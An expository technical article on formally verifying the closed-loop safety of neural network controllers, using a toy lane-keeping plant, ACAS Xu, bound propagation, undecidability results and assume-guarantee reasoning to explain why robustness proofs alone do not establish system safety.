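# Verifying the closed-loop safety of neural network controllers from properties of the network

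## The control loop, its safety property and what a network verifier can prove

A neural network controller is a neural network (a function with many numerical parameters set by training) that steers a physical system such as a car or an aircraft. Closed-loop verification means trying to prove mathematically that the system stays out of danger while the network steers it. It combines control theory, which studies feedback between a machine and its controller, with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct instead of testing them on samples.

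ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that such tests cannot rule out a fault in a network, because its inputs vary continuously and any test suite covers only finitely many of them.

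*Reluplex* introduced one of the early network verifiers, tools that prove facts about every input in an infinite set. Those facts concern a single pass through the network, from one input to one output. But a control loop can become unsafe over many passes, as the state of the controlled system changes between them.

### One turn of the loop

At any moment the physical system has a state s, the numbers that determine how it will move next. For an aircraft taxiing on the ground, two may do: its distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. A sensor h turns the state into an observation, o = h(s). The network π turns the observation into an action, u = π(o), for instance a steering angle. The dynamics f turn the state and the action into the next state, f(s, u), and the sensor measures again. Engineers call the physical system that f describes the plant. One turn of the loop is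 then

s_next = f(s, π(h(s))),

and the closed loop is sensor, network and plant acting on one another in this way over and over.

Some networks map observations directly to actions. The ACAS Xu networks each take five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and score five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In other systems, a perception network estimates the state from the observation, ŝ = π(o), and a separate conventional controller k, perhaps a one-line formula, computes u = k(ŝ). A proof about an action network has to show that its actions keep the plant safe, which depends on f, while a proof about a perception network has to show that its estimate is close to the true state, which depends on h. With a perception network, engineers can also write a contract for each part, stating its guarantees and assumptions.

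Much of the literature omits the sensor from the control loop. In their tutorial for the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li, Zhong and colleagues (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026) write the loop as f(s, π(s)), so the network receives the state itself. This assumes a perfect sensor, which is a fair idealisation for a speedometer but a poor one for a camera.

A plant with a single number x for its state is enough for worked examples:

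next x = 1.2x + u, unsafe when |x| exceeds 1.

For example, x could be a car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, with the lane's edges at −1 and 1. With no steering (u = 0), the car drifts 20% farther from the middle at each step. Starting at 0.5, it moves to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and then 1.037, which is outside the lane. If a controller receives the exact value of x and outputs u = −0.7x, the next x is 0.5x, so the distance halves at each step.

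### What it means for the loop to be safe

Safety here means that the loop never enters a given set of bad states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines it over a finite time, requiring the system to stay outside the bad set at every step from 0 to T, from every permitted starting state. The definition lets the bad set differ from step to step, which suits moving obstacles, and includes a bounded disturbance to the motion. The paper also requires every trajectory to reach a goal. Without this requirement, a car that stayed parked would meet the specification. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) poses the safety problem for all times t ≥ 0. This suits tasks such as lane keeping, which have no natural last step, while a finite horizon may be enough for an overtaking manoeuvre.

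Verifying safety over a finite horizon centers on the reachable set, the set of all states the loop can be in at a given time. If the reachable sets for steps 0 to T all miss the bad states, the system is safe up to T. Computing these sets exactly is intractable for most nonlinear plants with network controllers, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and possibly more. If the larger set misses the bad states, so does the true one. But the larger set can include bad states that the true one doesn't, which causes a false alarm. In the example plant with u = −0.7x and starting states between −0.8 and 0.8, the true reachable set after one step runs from −0.4 to 0.4. A cruder calculation bounds the two terms separately, with 1.2x within ±0.96 and u within ±0.56, so their sum lies within ±1.52. This bound is correct but can't prove safety, since it includes states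 beyond the lane's edge that the car can never reach. It is this loose because the calculation ignores that u always has the opposite sign to x and so cancels part of 1.2x.

Repeating such a calculation step by step determines whether the loop is safe over a finite horizon. To prove safety for unlimited time, engineers look for an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains every starting state and no bad state, the loop is always safe. In the example with u = −0.7x, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant because the loop sends it into the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. For harder plants, engineers search for certificates, which are functions of the state whose values establish the same thing.

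A method is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. A sound method may still fail to reach an answer for a safe system, as the ±1.52 calculation does. A complete method always reaches an answer, given enough time.

### What one pass can establish

A network verifier takes a network and an input-output property, which is a claim that the network maps every input in one set to an output in another. One of the ACAS Xu properties is that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advisory when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both travelling at more than 950 feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks they tried it on.

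Local robustness is the input-output property researchers check most often on image classifiers. It means that inputs within distance δ of a given input leave the output unchanged or, if the output is a number, change it by at most a stated amount. Distance is usually the largest change in any single input number. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. At one of them, they proved that no change within δ = 0.025 alters the advisory, but found a change within δ = 0.05 that does. This result holds only around that input, and the network may be more or less fragile elsewhere.

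Ivanov and colleagues compare the two verification problems. The network problem is to verify that if the observation satisfies one condition, the action satisfies another. The closed-loop problem is to verify that if the starting state satisfies one condition, the state at every later time satisfies another. The network problem does not involve f, h or time.

In 2019, giving the verifier the plant along with the network mostly failed, because solvers then handled piecewise-linear functions and typical plants are nonlinear. One could train a second network to imitate the plant, but Ivanov and colleagues objected that it is unclear what a proof about the imitation implies about the original. Current tools have removed much of this obstacle. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN accepts any function composed of supported operations, including products, sines and square roots as well as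 network layers, so it can take f and π as one function. The sensor can be included only if there is a formula for it.

### Bounds, and what to do when they are loose

The core of a modern verifier is bound propagation, and a very small network is enough to show it at work. Katz and colleagues use a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0:

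a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output y = a − b.

When x is positive, a = x and b = 0, and when x is negative, a = 0 and b = −x, so y = x in both cases. Suppose this is a perception network behind a perfect sensor, and we want to prove that its estimate y stays within 0.25 of the true x whenever x is between −1 and 1. The true error is zero, but a verifier has to prove the claim by computing bounds. Adding a final subtraction to the network makes the error e = y − x its output.

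Plain interval arithmetic computes a range for each operation in turn. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting x, which also lies between −1 and 1, gives a range for e of −2 to 2. As with the car, the calculation treats two quantities that vary together as independent.

The method that Li and colleagues describe keeps x as a symbol. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 1, then

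αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2,

where α may be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Working backwards from e = a − b − x, the verifier replaces a with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and b with its lower line, −αx, which gives

e ≤ (α − ½)x + ½.

The right-hand side can be as large as 1 with α = 0, but with α = ½ the x cancels and the bound is ½. By symmetry, e is at least −½. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to this tuning of slopes, which the tool does by gradient ascent. One backward sweep takes about as much computation as a gradient computation in training. The bound of ½ still exceeds the 0.25 in the claim, and no other α gives a smaller one.

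So the verifier splits the input range at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's input is never negative and the second's is never positive, so a = x and b = 0 exactly, and e = 0. For x between −1 and 0, the two neurons swap roles and again e = 0. Both halves satisfy the claim and together they cover every input, so the claim holds.

Two pieces are rarely enough for a realistic network. The procedure, known as branch-and-bound, discards each piece whose bounds suffice and keeps splitting the rest, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. It can split the input range, as above, or split on a single neuron, fixing it as active (passing its input through) in one piece and inactive (returning 0) in the other. The β in the tool's name stands for the multipliers that incorporate neuron splits into the bounds. Splitting the input range suits networks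 with few inputs. For images, which have thousands of inputs, tools usually split on neurons.

α,β-CROWN typically spends its effort in order of cost. It looks for a counterexample by gradient search, then tries a single sweep of bounds, and only then starts branching, until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

### Exact solvers and the limits of speed

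An older approach handles ReLUs exactly instead of using the straight-line approximation. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and once every neuron's status is fixed, the network is linear. A mixed-integer linear program encodes each neuron's status as a yes-or-no variable, and a general-purpose solver searches the combinations, of which there may be 2ⁿ for n neurons. Reluplex reduced the search by letting neurons violate the ReLU rule temporarily and repairing the violations along the way. Its developers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others.

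No technique of this kind removes the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some permitted input produces a given kind of output is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof converts 3-SAT into a question about networks. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's alternatives, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one alternative is true and 0 when none is. The sum of these expressions over n clauses is n exactly when every clause holds. A few more neurons keep the inputs near 0 or 1, so deciding whether the network can output about n also decides whether all the clauses can be satisfied.

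Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports on an annual competition for verifiers. Its problems include 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles in this way, with up to 100 variables, and at least two tools solved them all. α,β-CROWN came first overall and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers had an AI coding agent write over two months, came second. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming, an exact method, for smaller networks. On its own, mixed-integer programming does not scale to large networks, and Akinwande and colleagues report the same limit for closed-loop tools that rely on it. Image classifiers remain difficult even for the best tools. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of 60 robustness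 problems chosen to span easy and hard cases.

A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still give wrong results in practice. The soundness theorems assume exact real numbers, but networks and most verifiers compute with rounded ones, so a claim that holds by a very small margin may fail on the actual machine. Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, though not every one is a false proof. The organisers' long-term aim is to make tools output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a "verified" result is very strong evidence that the property holds, but it is a proof only if rounding errors and bugs have not affected it.

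The ACAS Xu networks show how network verification has progressed. In 2017 Reluplex took more than four and a half days of computing to prove one property on 41 of the 45 networks, and timed out on the other four. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. All of those problems concern which advisory a network gives in a single encounter geometry or a range of them. Whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision depends on the closed loop, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

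## Why a robust network can still make an unsafe system

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the closed loop of the ACAS Xu prototype allows collisions even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other, and usually found a route to one in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn back into it. Random testing rarely finds such collisions. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 on average when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging.

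These collisions are consistent with everything network verifiers had proved about ACAS Xu, because those proofs are open-loop, meaning that each is about a single pass through the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) covers only open-loop proofs.

### Two counterexamples

The example plant (next x = 1.2x + u, unsafe when |x| exceeds 1) shows that local robustness is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

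A network that outputs u = 0 for every input is perfectly robust, because no change to the input changes the output. Yet a car that starts at 0.5 under this controller drifts out of its lane on the fourth step, as before.

The rule u = −0.5·sign(x) always steers towards the middle with the same force. It is not robust at x = 0 for any δ, because the smallest shift across 0 flips the action between −0.5 and 0.5. But from any x between 0 and 1, the next position is 1.2x − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.7. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed, so the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant and the loop is safe. It stays safe even if the sensor reading is wrong by up to 0.4, because the car then steers the wrong way only when it is within 0.4 of the middle, and its next position is at most 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.98 from the middle.

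A ReLU network with a numerical output is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. Networks that pick from a list of actions, as the ACAS Xu networks do, have actual jumps. Somewhere between an input that produces "left" and one that produces "right", the advice has to change, and robustness fails there for every perturbation radius δ. Requiring robustness at every input would therefore exclude all such networks except those that always give the same advice.

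Several obstacles stand between a robustness proof and a safety proof, and most of them have a remedy of their own.

### Agreement without accuracy

A robustness check compares a network's outputs with one another, not with the true values. Suppose a perception network has a constant bias, so that its estimate is ŝ = x + 0.8, and the controller applies u = −0.7ŝ. Moving x by δ moves the estimate by δ, just as with a perfect network, so the check gives both networks the same result. But with the biased network, a car that starts in the middle of the lane moves to −0.56, −0.84, −0.98 and then −1.05.

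In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the estimation error into two parts. One comes from disturbances to the network's input, and robustness analysis can bound it. The other is the network's inaccuracy on undisturbed inputs. Their method assumes this second part is zero, and they consider it very challenging to bound in general. The assumption matters because perception errors, unlike the independent random noise in control textbooks, may be heavily biased and depend on the state (*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, 2022).

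An accuracy property would remove this obstacle. Such a property holds if the estimate ŝ is within some η of s for every state s in a given set. Checking it requires the true state corresponding to each input.

### Inputs outside every ball

A local robustness proof covers a small ball around one input, and the closed loop will mostly produce inputs outside that ball. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such balls cover on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by considerably more than 0.05, the largest radius δ used in the 2021 verification competition, so balls around the training images covered none of the test images. A faster verifier would not fix this, because larger balls can include images that the network misclassifies. In one of the paper's examples,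 a misclassified image lies only 0.2 from a training image, while a test image whose nearest training image is that same one lies farther away. Any ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image also includes the misclassified one.

Larger regions of other shapes do better. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) grouped about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known correct advisories into clusters that share the same advisory. They then proved 177 of the resulting regions safe, though for 52 of these the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories. They have no proof for inputs outside the regions, so they propose a run-time guard that detects such inputs and triggers a fail-safe action.

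Geng and colleagues replaced balls with activation patterns, which specify that certain neurons are active and certain others inactive. They proved that the network classifies every input with a particular pattern as "1", and 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit have the pattern. This is a large gain over zero, but a pattern describes the network's internal state, not what is in the picture. The evidence that images with the pattern show a 1 is statistical. No test image of another digit had the pattern.

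For a network with a few inputs, a complete remedy is to divide the whole input range into cells and check every cell. Images have far too many possible values to enumerate, since a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power 1.8 million. An alternative is to require global robustness, meaning that any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the range, give nearly the same output. Wang and colleagues note that existing methods can prove this only for small and simple networks. Global robustness also does not guarantee a safe system, since a network that always outputs 0 is globally robust.

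### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

Tests usually use a fixed set of inputs, but in a closed loop the network's actions help determine its next inputs. A network may be accurate on all the collected data and still make small errors that take the system to states the data doesn't cover.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, worked out when this spiral stops. Let e be the largest perception error during a run, and d the system's largest distance from the states in the training data. They assume that the error is at most R at the training states and grows by at most S per unit of distance, so

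e ≤ R + S·d.

The controller determines how far errors push the system:

d ≤ d₀ + G·e,

where d₀ is the deviation that would occur with perfect perception and G is the loop's sensitivity to perception errors. Substituting the first line into the second gives

d ≤ (d₀ + G·R) / (1 − S·G), provided that S·G is less than 1.

If this distance is also within the radius where the assumption about S holds, the system stays near its training data and the perception error stays small. The remedy is therefore to design the controller for a small G, even if it then follows the planned path less closely.

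They tested this on a vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA, with a network trained on about 30,000 images to estimate position. Two standard controllers drove the vehicle away from the training data, after which perception failed, while controllers designed under the extra condition stayed close to the data. However, the theorem requires a known linear plant, and S comes from sampled images, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the sampling. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) shows that a closed-loop guarantee needs an error bound at every point, not just a low average error, and that the number of samples needed for such a bound grows exponentially with dimension.

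### Errors that accumulate

Small errors at each step can add up to a large one. If an expert always keeps the example car exactly in the middle of the lane, every recorded demonstration is x = 0, u = 0. A network that always outputs 0 reproduces these demonstrations exactly. But if the car starts at 0.01 under this network, the offset grows by 20% per step and the car leaves the lane on step 26. With u = −0.7ŝ, by contrast, reading errors of at most 0.01 never move the car more than 0.014 from where it would be with exact readings, because each step halves the earlier displacement.

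Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this problem is general for networks that learn only from an expert's demonstrations. If the plant may be unstable, as the example plant is, every learning method's errors grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. The same can happen in a plant where disturbances die out on their own, if the learned controller is a smooth function with no randomness. The proof constructs two plants, each with its own expert, whose demonstrations do not contain enough data for the learner to tell the plants apart. Any smooth, non-random controller that imitates the expert well then destabilises one of the two plants. Demonstrations spread widely enough over the state space avoid this problem.

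The argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, f. A verifier knows f, so it can check whether the loop with a particular network shrinks or magnifies errors. But the verifier's over-approximations also compound from step to step, and *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tools of this kind can't give guarantees for unlimited time.

An invariant avoids both kinds of accumulation because it requires a proof about only one step. The network of Sirman and colleagues chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which damages the kidneys above a concentration C in the blood. If the concentration before a dose is c, and the dose adds at most C − c at its peak, the concentration stays at or below C until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies. They proved the step from one dose to all later doses in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs,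 and used the network verifier only for the one-dose property. The result assumes a simplified model of the body and an exactly known concentration.

### No definition of correct perception

A verifier can't start until someone states the property. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write it in terms of distances and angles. For a camera network, they would have to define, in pixels, the set of all images that show a runway from ten metres left of its centreline. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) argue in *CAMUS* that verified perception systems are lacking largely because nobody can formally specify which inputs are possible. Geng and colleagues argue that writing such a specification by hand is no easier than programming the task without machine learning. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) ranks finding the right properties among the hardest problems in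 verification and calls it the least discussed. Robustness is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to define which images show a given scene.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator to define the correct output. A simulator computes each image from a known scene, so the correct answer for every image is known, and a proof can cover all the images the simulator could generate. They did this for a toy version of a car's perception system. How far such a proof applies to a real car depends on how closely the simulator matches a real camera. When the perception network is part of a control loop, engineers can also calculate from the plant how accurate the network's estimates must be.

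### States and observations

Safety is a condition on states, while the network receives observations. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) describes two obstacles this creates for verifying a network that lands an aircraft using a camera. First, network verifiers could handle only simple input-output robustness properties, whereas a safety proof must account for the aircraft's dynamics, perception and controller together. Second, no mathematical model related the aircraft's position to the image the network receives.

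Verifiers that accept f and π as one function have since narrowed the first side. But Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the best closed-loop tools do not yet scale to the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

The second side can cause problems even when the sensor is perfect and reads only a few numbers. One ACAS Xu input is the angle to the intruder, which runs from −π to π. When the intruder is directly behind, a tiny sideways movement makes this input jump from one end of its range to the other. Robustness balls around the two ends do not touch, so a network can be robust at both and still give opposite advice in nearly identical situations. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at such a jump, a few seconds before impact. They consider the jump a strong candidate for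 the cause.

A formula for the sensor h would remove this obstacle, because a verifier could then treat the sensor and network as a single function of the state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry obtained one by simplifying the scene to two runway edges that an ideal pinhole camera records in black and white. They rewrote the camera's geometry as a network with hand-set weights and placed it in front of the controller. Such a formula is far harder to find for realistic images, which also depend on things like light and weather.

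### Limits on any algorithm

No algorithm can decide safety for every loop, even with exact formulas for the plant, sensor and network. Earlier work showed this for sufficiently complex plants with no controller. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) cites such results for nonlinear plants and therefore computes sound approximations.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, asked whether reachability becomes tractable for a simple but useful class of plants. They found that it is undecidable even for the most trivial plant, which just takes the network's output as its next state. In their proof, the loop runs a program, and its state holds the current line and the values of two counters. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. A ReLU network with six hidden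 layers can carry out one line per pass. The loop reaches the state "stop" exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether that happens for all such programs. A car's position can't grow without limit as a counter can, but the paper also cites an older undecidability result for networks whose neurons have an upper limit of 1.

The best result obtained is that the problem is semi-decidable for a class of plants that includes those that switch between several linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control. For plants in this class, an algorithm can compute exactly which states the loop can reach after one step, two steps and so on, and check each set for unsafe states. This search eventually finds a violation if the loop is unsafe, but it may run forever if the loop is safe.

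For this class, the search can in principle decide safety over any fixed number of steps, so the difficulty comes from the unlimited horizon. Undecidability also doesn't rule out a proof for a particular loop. For example, one line of arithmetic proved that the switching rule keeps the example plant safe for all time.

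## Dividing the proof between the network and the rest of the system

One way to prove a closed loop safe is to split it at the estimate ŝ and prove a property of each part. For a car with a perception network, one proof uses a model of the car's motion, but not the network's weights, to show that the car stays in its lane as long as every estimate is accurate enough. The other proof shows that the sensor and network produce estimates that accurate, and it doesn't need a model of the car's motion.

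### The assume-guarantee rule

This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists also use for hardware and software with many components. Let P be the safety property and let A be an assumption about the estimates, for instance that their error never exceeds some bound. The rule has two premises:

1. The plant and its controller satisfy P whenever A holds.
2. The sensor and network together satisfy A.

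If both are true, the whole system satisfies P.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves by contradiction a rule of this kind for communicating programs, and the same argument applies to a control loop. Suppose both premises are true but some run of the whole system violates P. The estimates in that run came from the real sensor and network, so they satisfy A by the second premise. The plant and controller therefore violated P while A held, which the first premise rules out.

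The rule is also complete, meaning that if the whole system is safe, some A makes both premises true. A can then be a full description of everything the sensor and network might output, but this saves no work because the description is as complicated as the network itself. A useful A is simple, weak enough for the network to satisfy, and strong enough to guarantee that the plant stays safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding such an A the main challenge of the method and say it is usually difficult manual work, though algorithms can derive some assumptions automatically.

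### An error bound for the example plant

Suppose the controller of the example plant receives an estimate ŝ = x + e, where e is the estimation error, and applies u = −0.7ŝ. Then

next x = 1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e.

The next distance from the middle is therefore at most 0.5|x| + 0.7|e|. If the car is in its lane, so that |x| ≤ 1, the next distance is also at most 1 as long as |e| ≤ 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. So A can be the assumption that |e| ≤ 0.714, under which the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant.

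A noticeably larger bound would not guarantee P, because at x = 1 an error of −0.72 moves the car to 1.004, which is outside the lane. The network with a constant bias of 0.8, which steered the car out of its lane on the fourth step, exceeded the bound. With a bias of 0.7, the car would drift towards a position 0.98 from the middle and stay there. This satisfies P, although it is poor driving.

The error the loop can tolerate depends on the controller. With the weaker steering u = −0.3ŝ, the next x is 0.9x − 0.3e and the error bound drops to 0.333. With u = −1.2ŝ, the next x is −1.2e and the bound rises to 0.833, the highest possible when u is a multiple of ŝ. A perception network that can't be proven to meet the bound for one controller may therefore be proven to meet it for another.

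### Circular assumptions

In practice, a network's accuracy depends on where the car is, because few training images are taken from off the road. Suppose the error stays within 0.714 only while the car is in its lane. The proof that the car stays in its lane then relies on an error bound that was proved only for a car in its lane.

Circular arguments like this can fail. For example, the statements "the car is in the lane if the estimate is accurate" and "the estimate is accurate if the car is in the lane", when both refer to the same moment, are true even if the car is in a ditch and the estimate is inaccurate. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives an abstract counterexample of the same kind. Sound versions of the circular rule add a condition that removes the circularity, and are usually proved by induction.

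In a control loop, the time delay removes the circularity, because the error at one step affects the car's position only at the next. If the car starts in the lane, the first estimate is accurate, which keeps the car in the lane at step 1, where the estimate is again accurate, and so on. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* builds this delay into the contract by requiring a component's guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than its assumption.

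Induction of this kind proves that bad events never happen, but not that good ones eventually do. For example, two drivers at a junction can each follow the rule "go once the other has gone" and both wait forever. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* extends circular rules to proving that good events eventually happen, which matters when a specification also requires the vehicle to reach a goal.

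Dean and colleagues' argument about staying near the training data is also circular, but it is valid because in their loop, as here, an error can influence only later states. They also showed that for some linear systems their condition S·G < 1 (error growth times the loop's sensitivity to errors) can't be relaxed. It can't be relaxed for the example plant either. An error of size 1 at every step moves the car by at most 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + …, so G is 1.4 and S must be below 0.714. If the error were e = −0.714x, the next x would equal the current one, and a displaced car would never return to the middle.

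### What robustness contributes

Robustness can now take its place in a safety proof. Let e₀ be the network's largest error on undisturbed observations, over all states in the lane. Let δ be the largest disturbance to the observation, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. The total error is at most e₀ + Lδ, so the car stays in its lane if

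e₀ + Lδ ≤ 0.714.

With e₀ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, any L up to about 10 is small enough. With e₀ = 0.6, L has to be below 2.3. With e₀ = 0.8, the inequality fails even for a perfectly robust network.

Wang and colleagues tested both halves of such a proof, though on different systems. For the network's half, they used small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They treated the output (near 0 for even, near 1 for odd) as the state estimate. For each of 100 test images, they let every pixel change by up to 0.01 and computed a bound on how far the output could move. For one network, the bound was about 0.1 on average and 0.29 at worst.

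For the plant's half of the proof, they used an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. All four of their controllers are stable, but with estimation errors of up to 0.05 and a further disturbance of the same size, they could verify only three as safe for the next 15 steps. With an error bound of 0.1, a tenth of the safe range, they could no longer verify one of those three. The digit network's worst bound was proportionally larger, at more than a quarter of the gap between odd and even. Wang and colleagues think loose over-approximation is the likely reason the network's bounds are so large.

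Their network bounds cover only the Lδ part of the error. For a camera, researchers estimate e₀ from data. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) takes the largest error at nearby training points and adds the distance to those points multiplied by the fastest rate at which the error can change with the state. If the training errors are at most 0.1, every state is within 0.01 of a training point, and the rate is at most 10, then e₀ is at most 0.2.

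The weak point is the rate. Dean and colleagues estimate the related quantity S from densely sampled points and add a safety margin, but the margin depends on a Lipschitz constant of the error function, which is again unknown. However many images engineers collect, a bound on e₀ obtained this way assumes that the error doesn't jump between them.

### The 2018 proposal

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed using assume-guarantee reasoning to verify autonomous systems that contain neural networks. Earlier compositional methods for computer-controlled machines did not cover neural networks, except for one that searched for failures but could not prove there were none.

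Their example is an automatic braking system with three components: the brake controller, the vehicle with its surroundings, and a network that classifies camera images of traffic lights. The property P is that whenever the image shows a red light, the vehicle's speed reaches 0 within 3 seconds. For simplicity, they leave out the distance to the light. The brake controller and vehicle share the contract C₁: whenever the class is "red", the speed reaches 0 within 3 seconds. Since C₁ does not mention pixels, conventional tools can check it.

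The network's contract, C₂, has to connect images to classes. Nobody can write down the set of all images of red lights, so C₂ is a collection of smaller statements, each of the form "every image within distance r of the centre c gets the same class as c". If C₁ and C₂ together imply P, the whole system satisfies P.

The last implication is the weakest part of the example, because the network could classify a red light as "green" without violating either contract if the image lies outside every region. The contracts therefore prove only that the vehicle stops for red lights whose images lie inside a proved region.

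In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) had worked out how to find the regions. They start from inputs with known correct labels and group nearby ones with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They keep splitting any group with mixed labels until every group has a single label. They then draw a ball around each group's centre, whose radius is the average distance of the group's points from the centre, because the outskirts of the group may belong to another label. For each wrong label, they use the verifier Reluplex to check whether the network scores that label at least as highly as the right one for any input in the ball.

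If the answer is no for every wrong label, the network gives the right label throughout the region. If it is no for only some of them, the proof still excludes those mistakes, which may be enough. In the braking example, mistaking green for red causes a needless stop but doesn't violate P.

In a first run on an ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues tried the 40 densest of 7,100 clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each. They proved 18 regions completely and found apparent mistakes in six. The system's developers confirmed that some of these mistakes were real but considered them unimportant borderline cases. A year later, Păsăreanu and colleagues completely proved 125 of their 177 regions.

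In one of the regions, the network always advises "clear of conflict". The region contains all inputs whose five values (rescaled distance, angles and speeds) differ from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by at most 0.28 in total. If each rescaled input has a range of length 1, this region fills about 0.05% of the input space, and 177 regions of that size would fill at most 8%.

The same procedure proved almost nothing about an image classifier. Gopinath and colleagues tested the ten densest clusters of MNIST digits and found misclassified images in all ten.

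The correctness of a proved region also depends on the clustering. If some inputs in the region require a different label from the cluster's, the network can match the cluster's label and still be wrong on those inputs. Gopinath and colleagues list this among the threats to their method and attribute it to unrepresentative training data.

### When the assumption fails

The run-time guard of Păsăreanu and colleagues has to handle every input outside the proved regions. Checking whether an input lies in a region is easy, but the fail-safe action must also be proved safe, which is harder. A car can brake when it can't classify a traffic light, but an aircraft in flight needs a fail-safe action other than stopping.

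The example plant shows what a guard costs. Suppose the guard rejects some readings, and the car doesn't steer at those steps. Its distance from the middle then grows by 20%, so it has to be within 0.833 beforehand to stay in the lane. Suppose also that the guard never rejects two readings in a row. After any accepted reading, the car must then be back within 0.833, even if it was at the lane's edge:

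0.5 × 1 + 0.7|e| ≤ 0.833,

which requires |e| ≤ 0.476 instead of 0.714. The proof now needs a more accurate network, as well as a new assumption about how often the guard rejects readings. That depends on the road and the weather, and no network verifier can establish it.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give experimental evidence of what happens when such an assumption is false. For each output of a car's perception networks, their method computes a set of states the car might be in, then steers and brakes for the riskiest one. They proved that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the set. However, they learned the sets from about 5,000 samples, and on new test data the true state was in the set only 91.2% of the time.

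Miao and colleagues simulated 54 driving scenarios that combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be extreme. The car was safe in all 54 with exact state information, but in only nine with the perception networks alone. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the car crashed or left its lane, but the logs showed that the true state had been outside the set, so these failures did not contradict the theorem.

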